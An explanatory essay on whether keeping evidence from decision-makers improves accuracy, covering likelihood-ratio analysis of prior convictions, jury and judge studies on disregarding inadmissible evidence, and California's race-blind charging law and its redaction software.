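Suppose the other evidence in a burglary trial makes the defendant's guilt 60% likely, so the odds of guilt are 60 to 40, or 1.5. His old conviction multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if he is guilty than if he is innocent. The conviction should have a ratio of 2, but jurors treat it as if the ratio were 10.

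| What happens to the conviction | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| The judge excludes it | 1.5 | 60% |
| Jurors hear it and weigh it correctly | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 75% |
| Jurors hear it and overweight it | 1.5 × 10 = 15 | About 94% |

Excluding the conviction leaves the jurors' estimate 15 percentage points too low, and admitting it leaves their estimate about 19 points too high, so in this trial they do better without it.

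Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which gives a general test. Let *O* be the odds from the other evidence, *t* the true likelihood ratio and *j* the ratio that jurors use. The correct log-odds are log *O* + log *t*. Without the conviction jurors stay at log *O*, so they are wrong by log *t*. With it they reach log *O* + log *j*, so they are wrong by log *j* − log *t*, which equals log(*j*/*t*). For evidence that points towards guilt and that jurors overweight, exclusion is nearer the truth only when

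*j*/*t* > *t*.

The left side is the factor by which jurors overweight the evidence (5 in the example), and the right side is the weight it deserves (2). The strength of the other evidence cancels out. If jurors treated the conviction as worth 3, they would overweight it by a factor of only 1.5, which is less than 2, so it would be better to let them hear it. Admitting and excluding the conviction produce equal errors when *j* is 4.

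The test makes it hard to justify excluding strong evidence on this ground. If a piece of evidence should have a ratio of 20, jurors would have to give it a ratio above 400 before excluding it made them more accurate. Weak evidence with a strong emotional effect is much easier to exclude, which fits Rule 403's comparison of probative value with danger. If jurors underrate a piece of evidence but still take it as pointing the right way, excluding it makes them less accurate.

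The break-even point depends on how one measures error. In percentage points, the two errors in the burglary example are equal when *j* is 6 rather than 4, so the two measures give different answers when *j* is between 4 and 6. Either way, a judge cannot measure *j*. She has to estimate both how much weight jurors will give the conviction and how much they should give it.

Jurors can also be closer to the correct probability of guilt and still reach the wrong verdict, because a verdict depends on a threshold. Courts don't put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but suppose that jurors convict at 90%. If the other evidence makes guilt 85% likely, weighing the prior conviction correctly raises this to about 92%, so they should convict. If they overweight it, they reach about 98% and still convict. If the judge excludes it, they stay at 85% and acquit. Exclusion is still better by the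 log-odds test, but it prevents a verdict that correct weighing would support.

With the same ratios, overweighting produces an unsupported conviction when the other evidence puts guilt between about 47% and 82%. Exclusion blocks a supported conviction when the other evidence puts guilt between about 82% and 90%. The first range is much wider, but the first mistake isn't necessarily more common, because prosecutors tend to drop weak cases and a good share of trials may fall in the second range. A court would need to know how trials are spread across the two ranges, and how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

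### Five reasons for exclusion

Preventing jurors' errors is only one reason to keep relevant evidence out. Imagining jurors who never make mistakes in reasoning helps separate this reason from the others.

| Reason for exclusion | Example | Would it apply to jurors who reasoned perfectly? |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors' errors | Coerced confessions | No |
| Parties' incentives | Hearsay | Often |
| Fairness to the accused | Past crimes as evidence of character | Yes |
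| Conduct outside court | A client's talks with his lawyer | Yes |
| Time | A tenth witness to the same event | Yes |

The traditional explanation of evidence law is that untrained jurors need protection from misleading evidence. Dufraimont (2008), in *Evidence Law and the Jury*, thinks this explains some rules well and others badly. She finds little support for the claim that juries are generally bad at finding facts. A rule that restricts what they hear should therefore address a particular weakness. One of her best examples of such a rule is the exclusion of involuntary confessions. Most people find it hard to believe that an innocent person would confess without being tortured, but in one count of the first 130 DNA exonerations in the United States, false confessions contributed to 27% of the wrongful convictions.

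A general rule like the one about confessions can improve verdicts even if the judge applying it would have been fooled as easily as the jurors. Dufraimont points out that appeal courts and legislatures make these rules, which bind trial judges too. But when a judge excludes evidence at her own discretion, as under Rule 403, she replaces the jurors' assessment with her own, which is hard to defend unless hers is likely to be better.

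The ban on hearsay is a poor example of protecting jurors from their own errors in reasoning, although people often cite it as one. The judges who developed it in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries worried mainly that an absent speaker had not taken an oath and that nobody could cross-examine her. Even a perfect reasoner would want to know how dark it was when the neighbour looked at the fire escape, and the officer who repeats her words can't tell him.

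Dufraimont also draws on the legal scholar Dale Nance, who argues that many rules exist to make the parties bring the best evidence they can. A prosecutor might prefer to call the officer because he is more likeable than the neighbour. If the officer can't repeat what she said, the prosecutor has a reason to bring her to court, and the jurors get more information. This works only if she is able to come. Another scholar, Richard Friedman, objects that the threat of exclusion is often a "failed bluff", because the party has no better evidence to produce.

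Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, show that a party's choices can mislead even jurors who reason perfectly. In their example, a man accused of robbing a shop at 10:00 p.m. has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. Jurors can learn from the video in two ways. First, it is more likely to exist if he is innocent, which Bull and Watson call its face-value signal. Second, jurors can infer something about what he privately knows from his decision to show it, but only if they can guess how guilty and innocent defendants decide.

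Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a video exists for 40% of innocent defendants and 20% of guilty ones. If everyone who had a video showed it, seeing one would favour innocence by 2 to 1. But if innocent defendants fear that a video will look like a prepared alibi and show only a tenth of theirs, while guilty defendants always show theirs, jurors will see a video in 4% of innocent cases and 20% of guilty ones. Seeing one then favours guilt by 5 to 1. If jurors instead believe that innocent defendants always show their videos and guilty ones show only a tenth of theirs, they will take a video to favour innocence by 20 to 1. They reason soundly from that belief but move in the wrong direction, because they are wrong about which defendants hold videos back.

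Bull and Watson conclude that a court should exclude evidence when what jurors might infer from its disclosure could outweigh its face value. They judge each rule by the worst outcome that rational behaviour allows. A court more interested in average results might admit the video, especially if jurors had usually guessed correctly in the past. The argument also assumes that the party has private knowledge and can choose what to reveal, so it does not cover every kind of evidence that courts exclude.

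Fairness to the accused can justify exclusion even when the evidence would make verdicts more accurate. In a passage that Souter quoted, Justice Jackson explained the ban on character evidence by saying that such evidence would weigh too much with jurors and would deny a man with a bad reputation a fair chance to answer the particular charge. The fairness reason would apply even if jurors gave an old conviction exactly the weight it deserved. Someone who had served his sentence could still be convicted on less evidence than his neighbour for the same crime, and he could do nothing to change that.

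Other rules are meant to affect what people do outside court. Attorney-client privilege protects a client's confidential talks with his lawyer, which may contain the best evidence in the case, because clients would say less if lawyers could be made to repeat what they heard. Rule 407 prevents an injured person from using later repairs to prove that the owner was negligent. If a landlord mends a stair after a tenant falls, the repair has some bearing on whether the stair was unsafe, but the landlord might hesitate to mend the stair if he expected jurors to hear about it. Rule 408 keeps out offers to settle a claim for a similar reason.

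Such rules can also hide a policy change. A legislature that couldn't agree to repeal an offence might instead make it nearly impossible to prove. *The Perils of Evidentiary Manipulation* calls the use of evidence rules to achieve substantive goals a "Faustian bargain" that threatens the legitimacy of criminal law and evidence law.

Saving time is the least controversial reason for excluding relevant evidence. If nine witnesses have already described the same crash, a tenth will probably add little, and the judge can refuse to hear him without doubting anyone's judgement.

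### The case for free proof

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wanted to abolish most of these rules. In the 1820s he argued for what he called a natural system of procedure, in which courts would look for the truth much as sensible people do in ordinary life. He accepted that courts might sometimes exclude evidence because it caused too much trouble, expense or delay, but not because jurors might misjudge it. In a passage that Dufraimont quotes, he wrote that judging evidence is what juries are for, and if they are unfit for this, "Better trust them with nothing at all".

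The philosopher Larry Laudan argued similarly in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006) that a court seeking the truth should let jurors hear nearly all relevant evidence. He doubted that judges can tell when jurors will give a piece of evidence too much weight. In the burglary example, excluding the conviction helps if jurors would treat it as worth 10 but does harm if they would treat it as worth 3. A judge who is guessing could easily confuse the two cases.

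Dufraimont replies to Bentham that competence isn't all or nothing. A jury may be good at deciding which of two witnesses is lying and bad at recognising a false confession, so restricting one kind of evidence doesn't imply that juries should decide nothing. This answers Bentham better than it answers Laudan, because someone still has to show that juries have the supposed weakness. Dufraimont herself cites Nance's remark that research has found many of lawyers' old assumptions about jurors to be false or far from accurate.

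Free proof also looks less attractive where lawyers control the evidence. In ordinary life, people can usually ask another question or look for another source, but jurors mostly depend on what two opposing sides choose to show them. Bentham's argument has less force against rules that make those sides produce better evidence. It has almost no force against the rule that protects confidential talks with lawyers, because that rule was never justified by the idea that jurors are easily misled.

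A defender of free proof can answer that courts should warn jurors about evidence instead of withholding it. Canadian judges do this with disputed eyewitness identifications, explaining why such evidence is less reliable than it seems. They may also give the jury their own opinion of the evidence, as long as they add that jurors are free to disagree. Most American states don't allow judges to comment this way, so a judge there who thinks jurors will misread a piece of evidence has fewer alternatives to excluding it.

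Until 1670, English judges could fine or imprison jurors for acquitting someone against the evidence, and for some time afterwards they could still reject a verdict and send the jurors back to reconsider. The legal historian John Langbein, whose work Dufraimont follows, argues that rules of evidence developed as these powers declined. Juries give no reasons, and appeal courts can seldom overturn their verdicts for factual mistakes, so it makes sense to try to prevent errors that nobody will be able to find later.

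Many courts in continental Europe exclude much less evidence on the ground that it might mislead. When ordinary citizens help decide criminal cases there, they generally deliberate with professional judges, who can object to bad inferences. German criminal courts must also explain their findings in writing, so an appeal court can check the reasoning.

A country can have juries without having rules as strict as the American ones. In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows prosecutors to use a defendant's past convictions to show that he tends to commit crimes of the kind charged, unless this would make the trial too unfair. An English jury may therefore hear about an old burglary for the purpose that Rule 404 forbids.

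## Do juries and judges decide better when evidence is kept from them?

Jurors who learn about a defendant's criminal record are more likely to convict, at least in close cases, and telling jurors to ignore something they have heard usually does not cancel its effect. Both findings support keeping such evidence out of the courtroom altogether. But jurors also guess at what they are not told, and researchers can seldom tell whether excluding evidence makes verdicts more accurate, because they seldom know what happened.

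### Criminal records and gruesome photographs

Most of the research uses mock jurors, people who read or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict. Everyone gets the same case, but only some learn that the defendant has a past conviction. If those people convict more often, the past conviction is probably the reason. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (Diamond and Casper, 1992) summarizes several such experiments, in which knowing about a record made mock jurors more likely to convict, especially when the old crime resembled the new charge. They became less willing to believe the defendant's testimony, and they also took the record itself as a sign of guilt, which Rule 404 forbids.

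Eisenberg and Hans (2009), in *Taking a Stand on Taking the Stand*, studied how a defendant's criminal record affected verdicts in more than 300 real trials in four large American counties. They found that when jurors knew about the record, the odds of a guilty verdict rose significantly in marginal cases, as Colb (2009) explains in *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*. Courts admit a testifying defendant's record because it bears on his honesty, but learning about it did not change how credible jurors thought he was, according to Dorf on Law's *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009).

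Eisenberg and Hans could not choose which juries would hear about a defendant's criminal record. Most of the juries that did were judging defendants who had chosen to testify despite the risk that their record would come out. These defendants' cases may have differed from the others in ways the data don't capture.

Larry Laudan, an advocate of free proof, and the legal scholar Ronald Allen dispute the usual reading of the conviction data. They reject the claims that hearing about past crimes makes jurors much more willing to convict and that past crimes are weak evidence of guilt. They argue that defendants with records are often convicted whether or not jurors hear about those records. This may be because prosecutors bring different cases against people with records, or because jurors suspect a record when a defendant stays silent. In either case, disclosure would do less damage than the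 experiments suggest.

Their other point, which matters more for accuracy, is that if past crimes are informative, a known record ought to tip some close cases towards conviction even when jurors weigh it perfectly. Eisenberg and Hans's result shows that jurors give records some weight in those cases, but not that they give them too much, let alone enough to justify exclusion under the overweighting test.

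Photographs of a victim's injuries raise the worry that jurors will convict out of anger. In an experiment that David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty published in 2006, mock jurors in a murder case saw gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The gruesome photographs made people angrier with the defendant, and the angrier they were, the stronger they thought the prosecution's evidence was. But mock jurors who saw either kind of photograph convicted more often than those who saw none. Gore therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a judge who excluded only the gruesome photographs might not change many verdicts.

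### Telling jurors to disregard evidence

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge can tell them to ignore it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and instructions to ignore it did not eliminate the effect, though they may have reduced it. A more recent article, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, describes the same general pattern, in which jurors who hear inadmissible evidence convict more often than those who don't, even when the admissible evidence is identical.

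One explanation, from research that Diamond and Casper describe, is that jurors build a story of what happened as they listen, filling gaps with their own knowledge, rather than storing evidence as separate items they can later delete. In one set of experiments, mock jurors heard a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. Jurors who knew that the search had turned up evidence of a crime were more likely to "remember" facts favorable to the police that no witness had mentioned, such as how experienced the officers were. A conscientious juror could set aside the result of the search and still rely on those false memories.

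Jurors may also be unwilling to ignore evidence they think is true. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reviews an experiment in which mock jurors ignored evidence when the judge called it unreliable, but used the same evidence when the judge excluded it because of how the authorities had obtained it. Someone who wants to reach the right verdict has a good reason to ignore unreliable evidence, but much less reason to ignore a reliable recording that the police broke the rules to get.

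Wistrich and colleagues found mixed results on almost everything else that might help people ignore evidence. Explaining why the evidence should be ignored improved compliance in one experiment and worsened it in another. Two studies found that juries were better at ignoring evidence after discussing the case, while a third found that discussion increased the influence of a criminal record. In another experiment, an inadmissible recording swayed mock jurors when the other evidence was weak but had no effect when it was strong, which resembles the pattern Eisenberg and Hans found in real trials.

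An instruction to disregard evidence can backfire. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago played a recorded injury trial to mock juries. The average award was $37,000 when the defendant mentioned that he was insured and nobody objected, but $46,000 when his lawyer objected and the judge told jurors to disregard the remark. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* suggests that jurors take an objection as a sign that the lawyer is worried, so the testimony seems more important. Steblay and colleagues similarly found that evidence gained influence when a lawyer challenged it and the judge let it in.

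Later experiments have not always reproduced the backfire, and some people overcorrect. In one study, jurors heard about a defendant's perjury conviction, testimony that he was honest, and an instruction limiting how they could use the conviction. They convicted him far less often than jurors who had never heard about the perjury. A judge who gives such an instruction therefore can't be sure how much the evidence will still influence jurors, or even in which direction.

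### Can judges ignore evidence?

Judges have legal training and know why the rules exist, so they might do better. American appeal courts generally presume that a judge who decides a case without a jury disregards any inadmissible evidence she has heard. Wistrich and colleagues tested this with 265 judges at five judicial conferences. The judges read short invented cases and decided them alone. For each case, one group read only the admissible facts, and another also read something they were supposed to ignore. In most of the cases, judges in the second group first ruled on whether they could use it, and for those cases the last column of the table covers only the judges who ruled against using it.

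| What judges had to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award $808,000 | Average award $2.2 million |
| The same man's demand for $175,000 | Average award $1.4 million | Average award $612,000 |
| A plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | 56% ruled for him | 29% ruled for him |
| The sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |
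| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award $778,000 | Average award $685,000 |
| What a drug offender told prosecutors who had promised not to use it against him | 78 months in prison | 86 months on average |
| Drugs and a gun that police found in a search | 24% thought the search was justified | 28% thought so |
| A confession police obtained after ignoring requests for a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% convicted |

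The settlement demands, the talk with the lawyer, the sexual history and the broken promise all clearly affected decisions. The effect of the old fraud convictions was smaller and only marginally significant. The results hold even if the judges who excluded a piece of evidence were an unusual group. Of the 48 judges who read about the woman's sexual history, including the 13 who admitted it, only 8 (17%) convicted.

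In the last two cases, the judges seem to have ignored what they knew, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate bias. In the search case, it had about an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only a 21% chance of detecting a difference of 10.

Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges are more careful when an appeal court is likely to check the decision. A judge who wrongly approves a search or wrongly convicts someone can expect an appeal, but an acquittal or the size of an award is much harder to challenge. They doubt that the explanation is that judges take constitutional rights more seriously than other rules, because judges also care a great deal about keeping lawyers' conversations with clients private. They think their own explanation needs more data. If it is right, jurors are badly placed to resist inadmissible evidence, because appeal courts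 so rarely overturn their findings.

Perhaps the judges could have ignored the evidence but preferred what they saw as a just result. That might explain the acquittals in the rape case, but it doesn't fit the settlement case. It is hard to see why a sense of justice would lead judges to award more after a high demand and less after a low one for the same injury.

*Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, by Diamond and Salerno, describes an earlier experiment in which Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave judges and ordinary people the same case about a defective product. Both groups were more likely to hold the manufacturer liable if they had learned of a damaging fact, even when it was inadmissible. This weakens the idea that jurors need protection from evidence that judges can safely see, but strengthens the case for having one person screen evidence and another decide. A judge who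 excludes evidence in a jury trial can be biased by it without affecting the verdict much, but in a trial without a jury she has to disregard it when she decides the verdict herself.

Some of the judges seem to have recognised the problem. One added a box marked "recuse self" to the questionnaire and ticked it. Wistrich and colleagues recommend assigning two judges to a case, so that the one who oversees settlement talks and disputes about evidence doesn't also decide who wins. However, both judges would have to learn the case.

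### What jurors guess

Withholding information works best if jurors don't think about what is missing. Diamond, Casper and Ostergren (1989), in *Blindfolding the Jury*, argue that courts too readily assume they don't. In American injury cases, for example, jurors generally don't hear whether the defendant has liability insurance, because they might award more if they knew that an insurer would pay. If most jurors already assume that drivers are insured, not telling them won't keep that assumption from affecting their awards.

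Suppose juries award $100,000 against a driver they think is uninsured and $120,000 against one they think is insured, and that 80% of juries assume the driver is insured if nobody mentions insurance. With insurance kept secret, the average award is $116,000. Compared with telling juries the truth, secrecy lowers the average award against an insured driver by only $4,000 but raises it by $16,000 against an uninsured driver, who has to pay it himself. To know whether secrecy helps, a court would need to know what jurors assume when they hear no evidence, as well as how they would react to the truth.

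Diamond and colleagues asked 192 registered voters in Illinois about a driver who took his eyes off the road and hit a pedestrian. The questions took a few minutes and didn't mention insurance, but 24% of the voters brought it up. If each of six jurors had a 24% chance of thinking about insurance, there would be an 81% chance that at least one would. Diamond and colleagues also cite a survey of 286 people who had served on civil juries. Of these, 54% had thought the defendant was insured, 8% had thought the defendant wasn't, and 38% said they had never considered it. Only 15% said their belief had affected the verdict, though people are not very reliable judges of what influenced them.

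Edie Greene, Kristin Hayman and Matt Motyl recorded the discussions of 90 mock juries that had read about a car accident. According to JD Supra, 96% of the juries discussed insurance, lawyers' fees or settlements with other parties. The plaintiff's insurance came up in 84% of them and the defendant's in 75%. Lawyers' fees came up in 48%, and many of the people who mentioned the fees wanted to raise the award to cover them.

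These discussions had no significant relationship to the size of the award, possibly because their effects offset each other. Some jurors want to add money for the lawyer, or because an insurer will pay, while others want to subtract medical bills that the plaintiff's own insurance has covered. But even if these effects cancel out on average, they may not for a particular plaintiff or defendant.

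Real juries have similar conversations. Researchers videotaped the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, with permission from the state's Supreme Court. About half of the cases were about motor accidents. In *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics*, Diamond and Vidmar (2001) use 40 of these juries to question whether courts can control what jurors consider by banning a subject from the trial. The jurors talked about insurance and lawyers' fees even though nobody had given them evidence on either. Diamond and Salerno explain that jurors think these subjects matter because the judge tells them to compensate the plaintiff fully. A plaintiff won't be fully compensated if a large share goes to her lawyer, and she may need less if an insurer has already paid her hospital bills.

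More than 95% of the jurors the researchers approached agreed to take part, but every party and lawyer in a case also had to agree, and they all did so in only 22% of eligible trials. The ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room* reports that the researchers also promised that nobody else would see the tapes. Outsiders therefore can't check how the researchers interpreted the conversations.

Jurors occasionally reveal what happened in deliberations that weren't filmed. *Provisional Assumptions* describes a case in which a man severely injured by an improperly installed power line won more than $5 million from the utility company. A witness had mentioned in passing that the company had insurance. Three jurors later gave sworn statements about what other jurors had said during deliberations, including that the insurer "would not miss" $5 million. Such statements show that jurors discussed insurance,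 but not what they would have awarded if they hadn't discussed it.

When a defendant does not testify in order to keep his criminal record hidden, jurors can also draw an inference from his silence. Drawing on real trials and a new experiment with 400 mock jurors, Bellin concludes that jurors penalise silence about as heavily as a known criminal record. The rule that hides the record may therefore do little to help a defendant who must stay silent to benefit from it.

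A defendant's silence is a poor guide to whether he has a record. In the four counties Eisenberg and Hans studied, 60% of defendants without records testified, compared with 45% of those with records. Silence was therefore about 1.4 times as common among defendants with records (55% against 40%). A juror who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a defendant has a record should raise her estimate to only about 58% when he doesn't testify. If she treats his silence as near proof, keeping the record out leaves her with a less accurate belief about his past than telling her the truth would have.

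### Explaining what is missing

Some researchers think judges should deal with jurors' guesses openly. Diamond and Casper tested this with people called for jury service, who watched a videotaped price-fixing trial. American law triples the damages in such cases, but judges don't normally tell jurors. Jurors who know may reduce their award so that the plaintiff doesn't get too much, and jurors who don't know may add something to punish the company, which the court then triples as well. The researchers varied whether jurors learned about the rule and what the judge said about it. Jurors were more likely to follow the judge's instructions when she explained the reasons for them.

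Steblay and colleagues also found that explaining a ruling may improve compliance, though the experiment in which a reason made things worse suggests that not every explanation will. A reason is more likely to help if it addresses jurors' worries. In an injury case, a judge could say that either side may or may not have insurance, and that people shouldn't receive more or less for the same injury because of it. If every jury hears this same instruction, it reveals nothing about the parties.

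This kind of explanation is harder to use for criminal records. If a judge tells jurors that the law keeps past crimes from them, but says this only at trials where the defendant has a record, she reveals that the record exists. She could say it at every trial, but this might make jurors think about records when they otherwise wouldn't have. Like these jurors, employers who cannot ask job applicants about past convictions can still guess whether they have any.

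Diamond and Vidmar would keep some facts secret from jurors and use other methods for the rest. Secrecy makes most sense for facts that jurors are unlikely to think of themselves, and for facts that change how they understand everything else they hear. The result of a police search is an example of the second kind, because once jurors learn it, an explanation can't restore their original memory of the testimony. Secrecy makes little sense for insurance, at least in car accident cases, because so many jurors already have it in mind.

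### Are the verdicts more accurate?

An experiment can show that evidence changes verdicts, but an invented case usually has no true answer to check the verdicts against. Researchers have therefore compared juries with judges. In a 1966 study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided the cases that juries heard in their courtrooms. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of 3,576 criminal trials. This is reassuring about juries in general, although both could agree and be wrong. It is weaker evidence about exclusion, because the judge has often seen evidence that the jury hasn't. If the judge would have convicted a man whom the jury acquitted, the jury may have erred because it lacked that evidence, or the evidence may have misled the judge.

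Among people with criminal records whom DNA testing later cleared, 91% had not testified at their trials, compared with 55% of defendants with records in the four counties. Most of their lawyers cited the fear that jurors would hear about the record. These cases show that innocent people have good reasons to stay silent and that juries convict some of them anyway. Since the sample contains only wrongful convictions, it can't show how many guilty people go free because jurors didn't hear about a record.

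Two of Wistrich and colleagues' invented cases come closer to having a correct answer. In the first, a man claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit, but he had privately told his lawyer that he never asked for one. Judges who heard a recording of that conversation and ruled it inadmissible were much less likely to find in his favour than judges who had not heard it. They failed to ignore the recording, and probably came closer to the truth as a result.

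In the second case, the man who confessed to a robbery had written down where the robber dropped his mask and gun, a detail the police had not told him. The law required judges to exclude his confession, and about four out of five of those who did so acquitted him.

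## Where else does the law hide facts from people who must decide?

Jurors usually never learn what a judge has kept from them. Other rules only delay a fact, so that someone makes a first judgement without it and then reconsiders with the whole file. California prosecutors must now follow this process when deciding whether to charge a suspect, and in most counties software hides the facts. Many employers must wait before asking about criminal records, and some crime laboratories give examiners information in stages. Doctors had much more freedom to keep risks from patients altogether until courts restricted it.

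### Race-blind charging

The California Legislature's *AB 2778* (2022) added section 741 to the state's Penal Code. Legislators hoped to reduce unconscious bias and to give the public more confidence in charging decisions. Since January 1, 2025, prosecutors' offices have had to follow four steps unless an exception applies:

1. **Redaction.** Software, or an employee with no part in charging the case, removes direct signs of the race of suspects, victims and witnesses from the police report.
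2. **First evaluation.** A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts decides whether the case should be charged at all, but not with which crimes.
3. **Second evaluation.** With the unredacted reports and all the other evidence available, the office makes the real decision and chooses the charges.
4. **Record.** If the two decisions differ in either direction, the office records the change and the reason for it. It must disclose both on request once the case is over, unless a legal privilege protects them.

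Suppose a police report describes a Black man in a black jacket who took a bicycle from outside Ana Ruiz's house. The redacted version keeps the black jacket but replaces the man's race and Ruiz's name with neutral labels, such as "Victim 1".

The California Department of Justice issued guidelines a year before the deadline. According to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024), the first evaluation has a "gate-keeping and recording function", and the same prosecutor should carry out both evaluations. According to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), offices have to remove only stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour or complexion, and only from the narrative part of the police report. A small office can do this by hand and write the first decision in a log.

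Offices may exclude ten kinds of case, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and fights caught on video. The Legislature allowed this because these cases depend more on forensic evidence or on whether a witness is believable, because suspects may have additional defences, or because racial hostility may be part of the crime. Offices can add other exclusions if they make the list and their reasons available to the public. The San Bernardino County District Attorney, for example, has added identity theft and computer fraud.

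The hate-crime exclusion helps explain why the law differs from the rule about old convictions. Race can be evidence of motive in a hate crime, but it has no proper bearing on whether the suspect committed an ordinary bicycle theft. Hiding it in the theft case therefore doesn't conflict with the requirement of total evidence, which covers only relevant evidence. Names are less clear-cut, because if the suspect and Ruiz have the same surname, they may be relatives arguing over a bicycle they share. The prosecutor won't find this out until the second evaluation.

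### How the software hides race

The software grew out of a pilot that began in San Francisco in 2019. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Blind Justice* that the first version combined hand-written search patterns with a program that recognises names. This version also removed hair and eye colour and the names of streets and neighbourhoods. It removed police officers' names because prosecutors may remember where an officer works.

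To test the redaction, the research team measured how well a researcher and several computer models could tell which reports involved a Black suspect. The score is the chance of picking the right report from a pair in which only one involves a Black suspect, so guessing scores 0.5. A model given everything in the file except the recorded race scored 0.92. The researcher, who read redacted reports, scored 0.70, not much better than the 0.63 scored by a model given only the alleged crime. But a model given the redacted reports scored 0.75, so an experienced prosecutor might also notice clues that the researcher missed.

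The current version, bc2, uses a large language model. It extracts the text from a scanned report, finds the narrative, and replaces the words that could reveal race. Because language models sometimes invent or alter text, bc2 compares the result with the original and tries again if too much else has changed.

The guidelines tell offices to validate AI tools but give little detail about how. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, bc2's developers, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. They used a more capable model, with corrections from human reviewers, to look for anything bc2 had missed. In the 1,067 reports best suited to this test, 3.3% of the redacted narratives still contained something the law requires offices to remove. The figure was 6.7% when they also counted locations, which bc2 tries to remove too. An earlier version had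 failed on 30% by that wider measure, partly because it missed police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers fixed these mistakes and tested the new version on the same reports, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

They also asked whether the law covers the right information. A language model rated each report for many kinds of clue, such as names, places and clothing. The researchers then used different sets of these ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white, comparing people within the same county.

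| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything in the original report | 0.82 |
| What the state's rules leave in | 0.70 |
| What bc2 is designed to leave in | 0.63 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged crime | 0.53 |

An office can therefore follow the rules perfectly and still leave strong clues, especially about location. The state's rules leave some predictive signal beyond what the basic facts provide, and removing what bc2 targets eliminates about 43% of it. These scores assume perfect redaction and come from a model's ratings, so prosecutors might be better or worse at guessing. They might also guess when they have few clues. Walia and colleagues warn that a prosecutor who expects most suspects to come from a disadvantaged group may assume that every redacted suspect does, and treat them all more harshly. This would be similar to the inferences jurors draw when information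 is withheld from them.

### Effects so far

Prosecutors in the San Francisco pilot completed just over 400 blind reviews and eventually charged 57% of those cases, compared with 52% of cases without blind review. After adjusting for differences between cases and between prosecutors, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no significant effect on charging, but the pilot was too small to rule out a moderate one. They had also found little sign of racial bias in the office's decisions over the previous six years, so there may have been hardly any for the software to remove.

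Prosecutors often changed their minds once they saw the full file:

| First decision, with race hidden | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors reversed themselves in 144 of the 416 cases, or 35%. These reversals don't measure the influence of race, because the full file also contained photographs, videos and later reports. Prosecutors were harsher at first, wanting to charge 68% of the cases. They may have felt less sympathy for people without names, or expected the missing evidence to be damning. They may also have chosen "charge" when unsure, so they wouldn't have to explain later why they were charging someone they had wanted to let go.

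Yolo County, near Sacramento, built the software into its case system in 2021. Prosecutors flagged faulty redactions, and the office took those cases out of the programme. *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (Route Fifty, 2021) reported that when a prosecutor changed a decision, the office reviewed the reason to check that it was racially neutral. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that a study of Yolo's data found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. This doesn't show that the software made charging fairer, since the office may have been just as even-handed before.

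A randomised trial should give a better answer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023), in a trial registration also titled *Blind Justice*, planned to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to either blind or ordinary review. They mainly wanted to test whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They also planned to measure its effect on the overall charging rate and how much time it takes. If the gap is 2.75 percentage points and blind review removes 90% of it, they expected an 81% chance of detecting the change. If blind review removes only half of the gap, a rough calculation on the same assumptions gives a chance of about one in three, so a null result wouldn't rule out a useful effect. In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that the trial had recently concluded but did not give its results.

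Counties have followed the law unevenly. Of the 58 county offices that Walia and colleagues contacted in early 2025, 29 were using bc2, 17 had another system, five said they weren't complying and seven didn't answer. San Francisco, where the idea was first tried, was one of the five not complying. Its district attorney said she needed about $1.4 million more a year for software and staff, and there is no penalty for failing to comply (GovTech, *Shifting to ‘Race-Blind’ Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys’ Technology*). Offices that comply differ in what they hide. In Los Angeles, Katz (2025) told prosecutors in *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging* that the software would also remove the languages people speak and the names of gangs.

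Offices using bc2 completed at least 119,030 blind reviews in 2025, but many attempts failed. The most common reason that offices recorded, in about 3,700 cases, was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. Los Angeles completed reviews in only 63% of the 93,091 cases it referred and gave no breakdown of the rest.

Cost may become less of an obstacle to compliance. In August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates, which decides when California must repay local governments for the cost of state laws, voted 6–0 that the state must pay for most of the new work, going back to July 2023. This includes redaction, the first evaluation and the record of changes, but not the second evaluation, which prosecutors had to do anyway, or blind reviews of crimes that offices are free to exclude. The local governments that brought the claim estimated the statewide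 cost at $50 million. The decision adds no penalty for offices that don't comply.
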